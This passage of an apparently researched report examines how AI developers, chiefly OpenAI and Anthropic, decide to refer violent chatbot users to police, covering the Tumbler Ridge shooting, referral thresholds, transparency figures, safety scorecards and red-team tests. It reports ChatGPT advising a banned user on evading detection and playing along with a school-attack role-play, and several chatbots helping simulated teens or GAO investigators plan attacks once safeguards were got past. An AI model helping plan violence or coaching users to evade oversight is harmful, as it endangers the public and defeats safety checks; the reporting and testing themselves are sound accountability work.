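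The user soon logged in again with a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that the user told ChatGPT about the ban, and that ChatGPT explained why OpenAI flags such content and gave advice on avoiding detection. The user kept discussing firearms, explosives and mass killing with ChatGPT for eight months. The reporter, Mark Follman, relied on chat records he had reviewed and on three sources. paNOW's *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that he does not name the sources. His account is detailed, but this makes it hard for others to confirm.

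On 10 February 2026 the user, then 18, killed two family members at home and six people at the local secondary school, five of them students, before dying by suicide. About 25 others were hurt, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI contacted Canada's federal police, the RCMP, after the shootings. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, pointed out that the company did not mention the banned account the day after the attack, Island Social Trends reports. OpenAI publicly confirmed the June ban on 20 February. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned its executives to Ottawa four days later, and ministers were disappointed that the company brought no substantial new measures. The justice minister threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. O'Leary's letter followed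 on 26 February.

Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that Follman has asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second account, and that the company has declined to answer. If they did, OpenAI missed another chance to make a referral; if not, its screening failed for eight months to catch someone it had already banned for violence.

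### The old test and the new one

In February 2026 OpenAI said it contacted the police when it saw an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Ordinarily, "credible" means the person might really harm someone, and "imminent" means they might do it soon. O'Leary used a narrower word when she explained the June decision, saying that OpenAI had found no credible and imminent *planning*. A person can be dangerous without a plan, or may have one and not type it into a chatbot.

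The revised criteria address that gap by no longer requiring a user to mention a target, a means and a time. Suppose a user writes for a week about wanting to become famous as a killer and uploads a photo of a gun, but never mentions a target or a time. Under the old criteria, a reviewer would have only one of the three required details. Under the new ones, the reviewer can consider the whole pattern and decide that the risk is high enough to report.

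The first Tumbler Ridge account may have come closer to the old test than OpenAI's explanation suggests. According to Mother Jones, the user later told ChatGPT that the banned conversations had specified a real shopping mall as the target. The means were guns, so perhaps only a date was missing. The victims' families allege that OpenAI flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026), though a flag is only an automated classification made before anyone reviewed the chats. The attack took place at a school, so a report in June 2025 might have identified the attacker to the police but given them the wrong location.

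O'Leary also wrote in her letter that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago", so that work had at least started before the attack. She did not say whether OpenAI then reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old criteria. Unless a company reviews its old cases again, a lower threshold helps only with users it reviews after the change.

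OpenAI changed its wording again in April. It now promises to notify the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", without the words "serious physical". The company may only have shortened the phrase, but the new wording, read literally, also covers threats that stop short of serious injury. OpenAI later cited a referral about cyberstalking as a success.

### What OpenAI promised Canada

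O’Leary made several commitments in the letter, and they differ in how far anyone outside the company can check them.

| Commitment | Who could check it | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep strengthening the referral criteria with the Canadian government and experts | Canadian officials, if OpenAI shows them the criteria | OpenAI has described the looser criteria in outline |
| Be transparent about its reports to law enforcement | Anyone | Partly kept: OpenAI gave one quarterly total in October and promised a fuller report for early 2027 |
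| Set up direct contacts with Canadian police | Canadian police | Unclear |
| Point distressed users to help in their own country or region | Any user who tries it | OpenAI said in April that ChatGPT shows localised crisis resources |
| Get better at catching banned users who return, starting with the most dangerous | OpenAI, unless it publishes results | OpenAI says it has improved its detection |
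| Periodically reassess the thresholds at which its systems flag violence | OpenAI, unless it publishes results | Unclear |

The last two commitments are the most relevant to what went wrong with the second account, and they are the hardest to check. OpenAI could make them easier to check without revealing anything useful to offenders, for example by publishing how many of the users it banned for violence later came back and how long it took to find them.

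Solomon welcomed the letter but said he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" to carry it out, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia claimed in its September lawsuit that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it had promised. This claim seems too strong for the referral criteria, since OpenAI now makes far more referrals than it did in 2025. The public record supports neither side on the less visible commitments.

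In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a letter to the town's newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities, according to Fortune (2026). Days later, OpenAI published its statement on community safety, which set out the new criteria for everyone, not only Canadians. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* notes that the statement does not mention Tumbler Ridge.

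### Why OpenAI referred so few users

OpenAI employees had been arguing about referrals of other accounts too. In the summer of 2025, staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met to review about ten cases and decide when the company should call the police. The Wall Street Journal later described the meeting, and Mint, an Indian business newspaper, summarised its report. OpenAI was then referring about 15 to 30 cases a year. The investigations staff wanted to refer many more. The legal team argued for more user privacy, reportedly echoing views that Altman had expressed inside the company.

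OpenAI's second reason was that calling the police too often could do harm, for example by distressing a young person and their family when officers turn up unannounced. This argument is serious because a teenager who writes violent stories has done nothing wrong, and a visit from armed officers could frighten the whole household, or go badly if the teenager is already in crisis.

OpenAI reached different decisions in two cases involving schools. It contacted the police about a Tennessee high-school student whose chats looked like preparation for a shooting. It did not contact them about a teenager in Texas who spent hours role-playing an attack on his own school, with ChatGPT reportedly playing along. He had uploaded a map of the building and photos of himself holding a gun. Employees debated whether to report him, and leaders decided against it. As far as OpenAI's staff know, he has not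 hurt anyone.

As reported, the Texas chats look at least as alarming as the ones from Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI made no referral in either case, and only one of the two users is known to have become violent. It is therefore fairer to judge the company's reviewers by whether they had good reasons, given what they could see, than only by what happened afterwards. The Texas decision is hard to defend on that standard, because the photos and the map connected the fantasy to a real weapon and a real building.

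None of these accounts attributes OpenAI's decisions to commercial pressure. Mint's summary gives privacy and the harm of police visits as the reasons for making few referrals, and O'Leary's letter attributes the June decision to the threshold. Neither mentions revenue, growth or a rival. Privacy is also a selling point for OpenAI, so a lawyer who argues for it may be protecting both users and the business. But that is an inference about motives, and the reported facts are equally consistent with staff sincerely disagreeing about privacy.

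OpenAI's legal team, which argued for fewer referrals in 2025, apparently still has a large say in them. Brian Fishman, the company's head of strategic risks policy, gave evidence to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024. According to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, he said that experts in the legal team make the judgement calls on referrals. That summary gets the month of the Tumbler Ridge attack wrong, so its other details may be unreliable.

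### From 30 referrals a year to 200 a quarter

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September. The old figure of 15 to 30 a year is roughly four to eight a quarter. If the two figures measure the same thing, OpenAI was making referrals at about 27 to 53 times its earlier rate.

The increase may partly reflect more ChatGPT users or better detection, and dozens of lawsuits have given OpenAI a strong reason to report when in doubt. The looser criteria probably explain much of the increase, because OpenAI already had hundreds of millions of users in February and could not have multiplied that number by 27.

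The two figures aren't equally authoritative, either. The older one is an estimate the Journal got from its sources, while the newer one comes from OpenAI, which gave no figure for any earlier quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that nobody outside the company can check the total.

According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, OpenAI also did not say which countries or agencies received the reports, how many concerned threats to a particular person, how many led to an arrest, or how many users or conversations the referrals came from. OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories as support.

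One of the stories is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who was accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. The arrest must have come around 20 June, so OpenAI made this referral before the quarter it was reporting on.

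The other story is the cyberstalking case from South Palm Beach, Florida. According to Head Topics' account of the inquiry, however, all 200 referrals concerned "credible and imminent attack planning". Both descriptions could be accurate if the stalker was also planning an attack, or if OpenAI again picked an example from outside the quarter. Without a breakdown of the referrals, readers can't tell whether the company is catching many more would-be attackers or has started to report a wider range of threats.

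The most useful missing number is the share of referrals in which the police found a real danger. If they found a danger in 180 of the 200 cases, that would suggest that OpenAI reports only the most obvious cases and that many less obvious ones never reach the police. If they found a danger in only ten, OpenAI would be sending officers to many harmless people. A reasonable trade-off lies somewhere between these extremes, and OpenAI may not know where it stands unless the police tell it what they found.

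OpenAI's regular statistics mostly count requests that governments make to the company. These include emergency requests, in which the authorities ask for user data without a court order because someone's life or safety appears to be at risk. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in one case, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. It received 28 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, which gives no figure for the referrals about violence that OpenAI makes on its own initiative.

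OpenAI does publish a count of its legally required reports on child sexual abuse, and it sent 126,597 of them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. The two numbers aren't comparable as measures of harm, because hash matching can detect known images but no similar method can detect a person's intentions. They do show that a developer can report on a very large scale when the law specifies what to report and a central body receives the reports. For threats of violence, OpenAI has to decide which ones to report and whom to contact.

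### Anthropic's wording

Anthropic gives itself more freedom to report users than OpenAI does, and promises less. Its privacy policy effective 10 September 2026 allows it to disclose user data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The harm does not have to be imminent, and serious harm to property alone is enough.

Anthropic applies a narrower standard when the authorities make an emergency request. In its report on government requests for the second half of 2025, it limits emergency disclosures to the "danger of death or serious physical injury to a person". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* compares the two wordings. It adds that Anthropic recorded no emergency requests from law enforcement in that half-year, and that the report does not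 count referrals Anthropic makes on its own.

If a user threatened to burn down an empty warehouse, Anthropic could report that user on its own initiative, because its privacy policy covers threats to property. If the police asked for the same user's data without a court order, the request would meet the emergency standard only if the fire might hurt someone.

A sensible reason for the difference is that a strict emergency rule protects users from officials who want to skip the courts, and that danger is smaller when the company contacts the police first. Either way, though, the police get the user's chats without a judge's approval. A user who reads only the emergency rule would also misunderstand when Anthropic might go to the police.

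Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to report people whom OpenAI's policy would not cover, such as someone who plans to wreck a building next year. But the privacy policy, like Anthropic's rules on account action, does not require the company to act, while OpenAI has committed to notifying the police once a case meets its threshold.

### Threats in Claude chats

Three referrals from Anthropic became public between August and December 2026. In the first, a man wrote to Claude on 14 August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic told San Francisco police four days later and banned the account. By 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026).

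In Lee County, Florida, a 30-year-old woman wrote to Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. At about 1 a.m. the next day, someone using the same account mentioned a new gun. Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’* reports, citing the arrest record, that Anthropic's automated system flagged the conversation and the company's human reviewers contacted the police. Deputies detained her at home without incident. Court records list a felony charge on 30 September for a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary, and reportedly denied intending an attack, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*.

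The third case began on 24 November, when a man in Namyangju, near Seoul, told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives there as cargo. Anthropic alerted the FBI immediately, according to police accounts in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026). The FBI asked for help from South Korea's police, who traced him through his internet address. On 2 December, with a tactical unit standing by, officers searched his apartment and found no explosives. The man said he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke because he disliked its answers, and the officers decided he posed no danger.

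A fourth case looks similar, but Anthropic's role is less clear. In San Antonio, Texas, police arrested a 22-year-old man over questions he asked an Anthropic chatbot on 11 August about a shooting at a nearby elementary school. The FBI had alerted the police, but Tom's Hardware does not say who alerted the FBI.

All three users Anthropic reported had named a target and a weapon, so even a reviewer with a high threshold might have reported them, and these cases don't show that Anthropic's threshold is low. Yet the police made no arrest in San Francisco for at least two weeks after the referral, and in Namyangju they concluded that there was no threat. Explicit threats are easy to spot, but they often come from people who are merely angry. The Tumbler Ridge user wrote scenarios, which are easier to dismiss as fiction. So a threshold based on how explicit the words are will tend to catch angry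 people and miss some who are more dangerous.

Two of the three users threatened Anthropic itself. The company says it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". Its security team also regularly tells police forces across the US about threats, according to Freedom Bunker, which cites The American Prospect. Anthropic is entitled to protect its staff, and it may know enough about its own offices to judge such threats well, but it is unclear whether it works as hard on a threat to a stranger's former girlfriend. The Lee County case suggests that it does act on threats to others, though three cases are too few to show a pattern. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'* notes that the company has not publicly explained why it referred the Korean user.

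The Korean case also shows how long police can take to act on a report. Eight days passed between the message and the search, although Anthropic contacted the FBI at once. A report about someone abroad may have to pass through the FBI, a national police force and a local station before anyone acts on it. If the threat had been real and imminent, the search might have come too late. Direct contacts like those OpenAI promised Canada could shorten such a delay by several days.

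All of these cases involve OpenAI or Anthropic, so they don't show when Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI would report a chatbot user. A company with no famous case may still make referrals, since outsiders usually hear of a referral only when the police, a court or a journalist reveals it.

### More reports or fewer

The best argument for more reporting is that the police can combine a developer's information with their own. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had the user's violent chats. The police already had a history of mental health contacts with the user, according to Hindustan Times. The user had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox, according to The Decoder. OpenAI judged the case on only part of this information, "what we could see" in O'Leary's words. A referral might not have prevented the attack, but it would have let someone put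 these facts together.

A ban without a referral can leave the developer knowing less about a user. Before the ban, OpenAI had flagged the user's account and reviewers had read it. Afterwards, the user was on a new account that OpenAI had not linked to the old one, and the police still knew nothing about the chats. If the police had known in June, OpenAI's failure to recognise the returning user would have mattered less.

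Specialists in threat assessment, who judge whether a worrying person is likely to become violent, told Follman that human-like conversations with chatbots appear to have sped up violent thinking and planning in several high-risk cases. If that is right, a long conversation with a chatbot may itself be a warning sign, not just a record of one. The developer would also have more responsibility to act, because its product would be adding to the danger.

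The main argument against more reporting is the number of harmless people it would affect. In the invented example of a chatbot with 100 million users, 5,000 harmless people and 81 planners remained after human review. No sensible company would send the police to all of them. OpenAI therefore investigates potentially serious cases in more depth and assesses the risk against structured criteria before deciding on a referral. The quality of this further review matters more than the sensitivity of the classifier, because a mistake at this stage can send police to a harmless person's home.

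Police capacity is a weaker objection at the current number of referrals. A YouTube representative told the Southport Inquiry that British authorities would be "inundated" if the site reported all the hate speech it removes, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. That is surely true, because YouTube removes huge amounts of hate speech every day. OpenAI makes far fewer referrals, about 200 a quarter, spread over an unknown number of countries. Even 800 a year would be fewer than ten for every million users. Capacity would become a problem if a law required developers to report every flagged conversation, or if they did so for fear of lawsuits.

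Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has warned against such a law. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he sees no significant difference between email and a chatbot. The comparison is a good one for private thoughts, but a chatbot also replies to the user, and in the Texas case its replies made the fantasy more detailed. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, raised a concern that applies despite this difference. He said that companies already hold vast amounts of sensitive information and have great discretion over it, and that compulsory reporting would add to an existing surveillance problem.

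More reporting could also discourage people from saying that they are in trouble. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot before he tells anyone else, and ChatGPT could point him to a crisis line. He is less likely to type those thoughts if he has read about a woman whose "diary" led to a felony charge. The Lee County sheriff told users that they are "never truly anonymous". That warning may deter a few people from making threats and some from asking for help. How many fall into each group is unknown, so this argument rests more on a plausible mechanism than on measurements.

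People who intend harm can use models whose conversations nobody monitors. Adam Hadley, who directs the think tank Tech Against Terrorism, told the Southport Inquiry about models that anyone can download, run at home and strip of their safety limits. If users come to expect that large developers will report them, careful users may move to such models while impulsive users stay. Developers would then report more people who are angry and fewer who are planning harm.

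A developer can also contact someone other than the police. OpenAI alerts parents, and in April it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support. A call from a friend or relative will often do more good than a visit from an officer, and it does less harm if the user was flagged by mistake. A reviewer still has to read the conversation carefully, because the contact may be the person in danger.

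On balance, the evidence favours more referrals than OpenAI made in 2025, when its investigators were asking for more and its leaders turned down cases as worrying as the one in Texas. It does not support referring every user a reviewer finds disturbing. Whether 200 referrals a quarter is too many or too few depends on what the police found when they followed up.

### Charges over private chats

A referral can lead to a prosecution even when nobody was in danger, and the law on this is unsettled. The Florida statute used in Lee County covers a threat sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", which would not normally include a private diary. Claude's users are typing to a machine, but Anthropic's employees may read what they type if the system flags it. The company's monitoring could therefore turn a private outburst into a threat that another person may view.

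South Korean police face a similar question about the man in Namyangju. They have not formally booked him and are reviewing whether they can charge him, since he wrote his threat to a chatbot and did not post it in public. But the chatbot belonged to the company he was threatening, so in a sense his message did reach its target.

Courts will also need to see both sides of the conversation. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. It is unclear whether Anthropic sent Claude's replies to the FBI in the Korean case. A user who raises violence unprompted is in a different position from one who goes along with a story that the chatbot keeps making darker, but their messages alone may look the same. A developer has an interest in leaving out its model's part, so it should have to hand over the full conversation whenever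 it reports someone.

Florida has already prosecuted one ChatGPT user under the same statute. In March the man wrote to ChatGPT about killing his ex-girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He pleaded guilty in August to charges that included written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation. Because he pleaded guilty, his case did not settle whether words typed to a chatbot count as a threat to anyone.

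## How the developers' promises and records compare

Outsiders can compare developers by their promises, their disclosures about enforcement, and their products' behavior in tests. These comparisons can give different results. A developer could publish a detailed policy on violent threats while its chatbot helps a teenager plan an attack, and a developer that publishes very little could have excellent reviewers. Most scorecards measure promises because outsiders can read a company's policies but can't observe its reviewers at work.

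### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what 16 companies had done about the promises they made from July 2023 onwards. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. For example, the promise to prioritise research on societal risks became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. The researchers gave a company a point for an indicator if they found one of its own public documents showing that it had met the indicator. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

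OpenAI came first with 83%, the equivalent of 25 out of 30 indicators. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60%. The companies did much worse on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The average for that was 17%, and eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero.

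Apple ranked last, but it signed in July 2024, a year after the first seven companies, and so had only five months to produce anything that would count toward its score. xAI has no score because it did not sign.

A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. The yes-or-no scoring can also be generous, since a company with five people on its trust and safety team could get the same point as one with 500.

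Like the pledge, the 30 indicators don't cover account bans or police referrals. The evidence for OpenAI's top score ends about six months before its managers decided not to refer the Tumbler Ridge case to police. The score isn't wrong, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a measure of how OpenAI handles dangerous users.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on a pledge six months after making it, listing what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. The last point matters because a company can easily promise what it already does.

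### Scores for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, covering whether a company identifies risks, measures them, reduces them, and has people with the authority to act on them. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

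Low scores are partly to be expected when a young industry is judged by standards written for nuclear power stations. The researchers therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. Suppose one company gets 80% for its threat models and nothing for its audits, and another gets the reverse. Each averages 40%, but a company that borrowed from both would get 80%. For the twelve real frameworks this figure is 54%, three times the median score. Companies would find it hard to argue that these commitments are impractical, because competitors have already published them.

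The gap is widest for governance, where a company that copied the best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75% and Microsoft 25%. Without people in these roles, it is unclear who could stop a release that the rest of the company wanted.

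These scores measure the companies' written frameworks. A company can ignore a good framework, or take precautions that it never wrote down. The frameworks also leave out everyday harm, so catching stalkers doesn't raise a developer's score.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on more than documents. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gave seven outside experts evidence on nine companies, collected up to 3 June and covering 37 indicators in six areas. The experts graded each company in the areas they knew and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

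On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. The table shows the three areas closest to misuse alongside the White House scores.

| Company | White House commitments, to the end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Safety frameworks, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Current harms, 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
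| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C | B- |
| Anthropic | At least 60% | B- | B- | B+ |
| Google | At least 60% | C | C | B- |
| Meta | At least 60% | C- | D- | D+ |
| Microsoft | At least 60% | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | D | F | D |

Anthropic leads on safety frameworks in both the index and the 2025 evaluation, but the two results are not independent. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI, which produced the 2025 evaluation, and also used SaferAI's evidence, though the institute's experts did their own grading.

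The "current harms" grade comes closest to measuring misuse, but it combines nine quite different factors. Four are safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the others include watermarking, privacy and military work. A company could therefore improve its grade by labelling AI-made images better while doing nothing about violent users.

One of the nine, a record of serious incidents and how each company responded, is new in this edition and explains much of xAI's F. In January 2026 people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs. Researchers estimated that it made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI first warned that users who made illegal content would face consequences, and announced technical limits eleven days later. Reporters found that people could still make such images in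 the separate Grok app.

The incident record is a poor basis for ranking the other companies. Anthropic's main entry on misuse is a suspected Chinese espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which became public because Anthropic announced it. A company that had not detected or disclosed such a campaign would have a cleaner record. OpenAI's entries include Tumbler Ridge and a South Korean case in which prosecutors allege that a woman consulted ChatGPT before poisoning three men, two of whom died. Both are serious, but a product with hundreds of millions of users will appear in more criminal cases than an equally safe product with fewer users.

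The experts credited OpenAI for regularly reporting on the malicious uses it disrupts. But no indicator is devoted to account bans, appeals or police referrals, so whether a developer reports dangerous users to the police has no direct effect on its grade.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on enforcement, though seldom the same ones. The table uses January to June 2026 where possible.

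| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | No worldwide total on its transparency page | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | No worldwide total on its transparency page | 398,000, of which 42,000 succeeded |
| Police referrals on its own initiative | No figure for these months; more than 200 from July to September | No figure in its Transparency Hub |
| Emergency requests from authorities, July to December 2025 | 10 received, data disclosed in 1 | None received |
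| Emergency requests from authorities, January to June 2026 | 28 received; no count of disclosures on its transparency page | No figure in the July 2026 edition of its hub |
| Child-abuse reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house | 126,597 | 15,079 |

Of the two numbers needed to compare them, OpenAI publishes only its referrals to the police and Anthropic publishes only its bans. Readers therefore can't tell from these figures which company is more likely to report a banned user to the police.

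Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI would be harder to add to this table. Google and Microsoft run email and file storage, Meta runs Facebook and Instagram, and Grok operates inside the social network X. A company-wide count of child-abuse reports would mix reports from chatbots with reports from these other services, so it would have to be split by product to be comparable with OpenAI's.

The European Union has tried to make companies' reports easier to compare by requiring online services to use a standard format. OpenAI's filing covers its account restrictions and user complaints in the EU for all of 2025. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) links to a filing that covers only some features of its chatbot, from May to December 2025. Companies also still have to decide what to count in each category. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*,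 the company counts warnings to users as suspensions, and counts two actions over one piece of content separately. Its filing therefore shows more suspensions than the number of people it actually suspended. OpenAI cautions that the data may not be comparable with data from other services or other years.

Emergency requests seem more comparable, since the authorities initiate them, but their number still depends on how many users a company has and how often the police think of asking it. Emergency requests to OpenAI nearly tripled from one half-year to the next, but ordinary requests for account records, such as names and payment details, grew at almost exactly the same rate, from 224 to 620. The increase therefore looks more like growing police interest in ChatGPT generally than a surge in emergencies.

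In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests authorities made for conversation content using a warrant or similar legal process, but only one of the ten emergency requests. The totals don't show whether it was protecting users from weak requests or being too strict with good ones.

### Why the counts do not rank the companies

OpenAI sent the clearing house about 8.4 times as many child-abuse reports as Anthropic. This could mean that more abusers use ChatGPT, that OpenAI is better at finding them, or that it has more users.

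Product features also affect the number of reports. People can upload images to both companies' chatbots, but OpenAI has also offered tools for making images and video, which give offenders another reason to use its products. Detection effort changes the number of reports even when the amount of abuse stays the same. Anthropic's classifier for previously unknown images produced 13% of its reports in the first half of 2026. Switching it off would have made Anthropic's record look better by lowering the number of reports, but would have left children worse off.

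Definitions also differ. OpenAI counted 126,597 reports containing 126,226 pieces of content, so some reports presumably contained no image or video, and others may have contained dozens. Anthropic divides its reports into hash matches, new images and other exploitation, such as grooming, but these categories add up to 14,825, and it doesn't explain the remaining 254 reports.

The following example uses invented numbers for three companies and assumes one report for each offender caught.

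| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Users who upload abuse material | 10,000 (1 in 10,000) | 5,000 (5 in 10,000) | 1,000 (1 in 10,000) |
| Share of them caught | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| Reports | 9,000 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Reports per million users | 90 | 200 | 90 |
| Offenders missed | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 |

Company A catches 90% of its offenders, and its users are no more likely to offend than Company C's, but it looks the worst when companies are compared by total reports. Company B sends less than a quarter as many reports as Company A but misses three times as many offenders.

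Dividing by the number of users doesn't solve the problem. Company B now has the highest figure, and a reader who takes reports as a sign of diligence would rank it first, even though it catches less than half of its offenders. If it raised its detection rate from 40% to 80%, its reports would double to 4,000. A newspaper could then truthfully write that reports of child abuse at Company B had doubled, even though the increase came from better detection.

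The number of reports a company makes equals its number of users times the share who offend times the share of offenders it catches. A company that publishes only its numbers of reports and users therefore doesn't reveal either share. An outside auditor could partly measure the share caught by uploading harmless test images whose fingerprints the company had added to its database, then counting how many the company detected. This wouldn't test how well the company detects new images.

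The number of reports a developer sends can be a poor measure of the harm its product causes. Grok made an estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children in under two weeks, which is more than the number of reports Anthropic sent in six months. Images and reports are different units, and not every sexualised image meets the legal definition of abuse material. But a developer would have a count of zero if it reported none of the images its product made, even if there were thousands.

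### Tests with accounts posing as teenagers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by sending the same requests to several products. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, did this with CNN in November and December 2025. They tested ten chatbots across 18 scenarios, posing as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland who appeared to be planning school shootings, political assassinations or synagogue bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

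Malay Mail's *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026) reports that eight of the ten chatbots gave help, including advice on weapons and places to attack, in more than half of their responses. According to ASIS International, an association for security professionals, the two worst performers were Perplexity, which helped in 100% of responses, and Meta AI, which helped in 97%. ChatGPT gave maps of a high school campus to a user interested in school violence. Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks* puts ChatGPT's rate at 61%, but this figure may be unreliable because the article also attributes to ChatGPT a remark about shrapnel that other outlets attribute to Google's Gemini.

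Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped. Claude also discouraged the user from violence in 76% of its responses and often suggested a crisis line. A bare refusal withholds information, but a frightened or angry boy might respond to being told where to get help.

Google objected that the researchers had tested an older model. It said its current model had responded appropriately to most of the prompts and had given no "actionable" information beyond what people could find in a library or online. The last point concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what is already available from other models and sources. It has some force for a school map, which may be on the school's own website. But unlike the website's owner, the chatbot had the boy's earlier messages as evidence of why he wanted the map. Meta made no such argument and said it had taken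 immediate steps to fix the problem.

The head of the watchdog, Imran Ahmed, concluded that the technology to prevent this harm exists and that companies lack the will to put safety before speed and profits. Claude was already on sale and refused most of the time, which is strong support for his claim about the technology. But a test of answers can't establish companies' motives. A company could fail because it was in a hurry, worried about refusing too many innocent questions, or did poor engineering work.

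Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour. Eighteen scenarios are enough to distinguish a rate of 97% from one below 50%, but not to rank chatbots with similar rates. The scenarios also don't measure wrongful refusals, so a chatbot that refused every question about schools would have ranked first despite being useless to a teacher.

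NDTV's *Major AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan School Shootings, Bombings* reports that the researchers were unsure Claude would do as well again because Anthropic had since dropped a longstanding safety pledge. That pledge was about pausing development of dangerous models, so dropping it wouldn't by itself make Claude more willing to help a school shooter. The better reason for doubt is that Anthropic, like its competitors, replaces its models every few months.

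### Covert tests by US government investigators

Investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tried harder to hide what they wanted than the boys in those tests, who made little effort. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the investigators tested the four products in spring 2026 without telling the developers. They randomly assigned two of the products to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid.

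GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four products initially resisted but eventually gave investigators a target in a major city and a method of attack. The investigators used common techniques for getting around safeguards and needed less than 12 hours with each product. They checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

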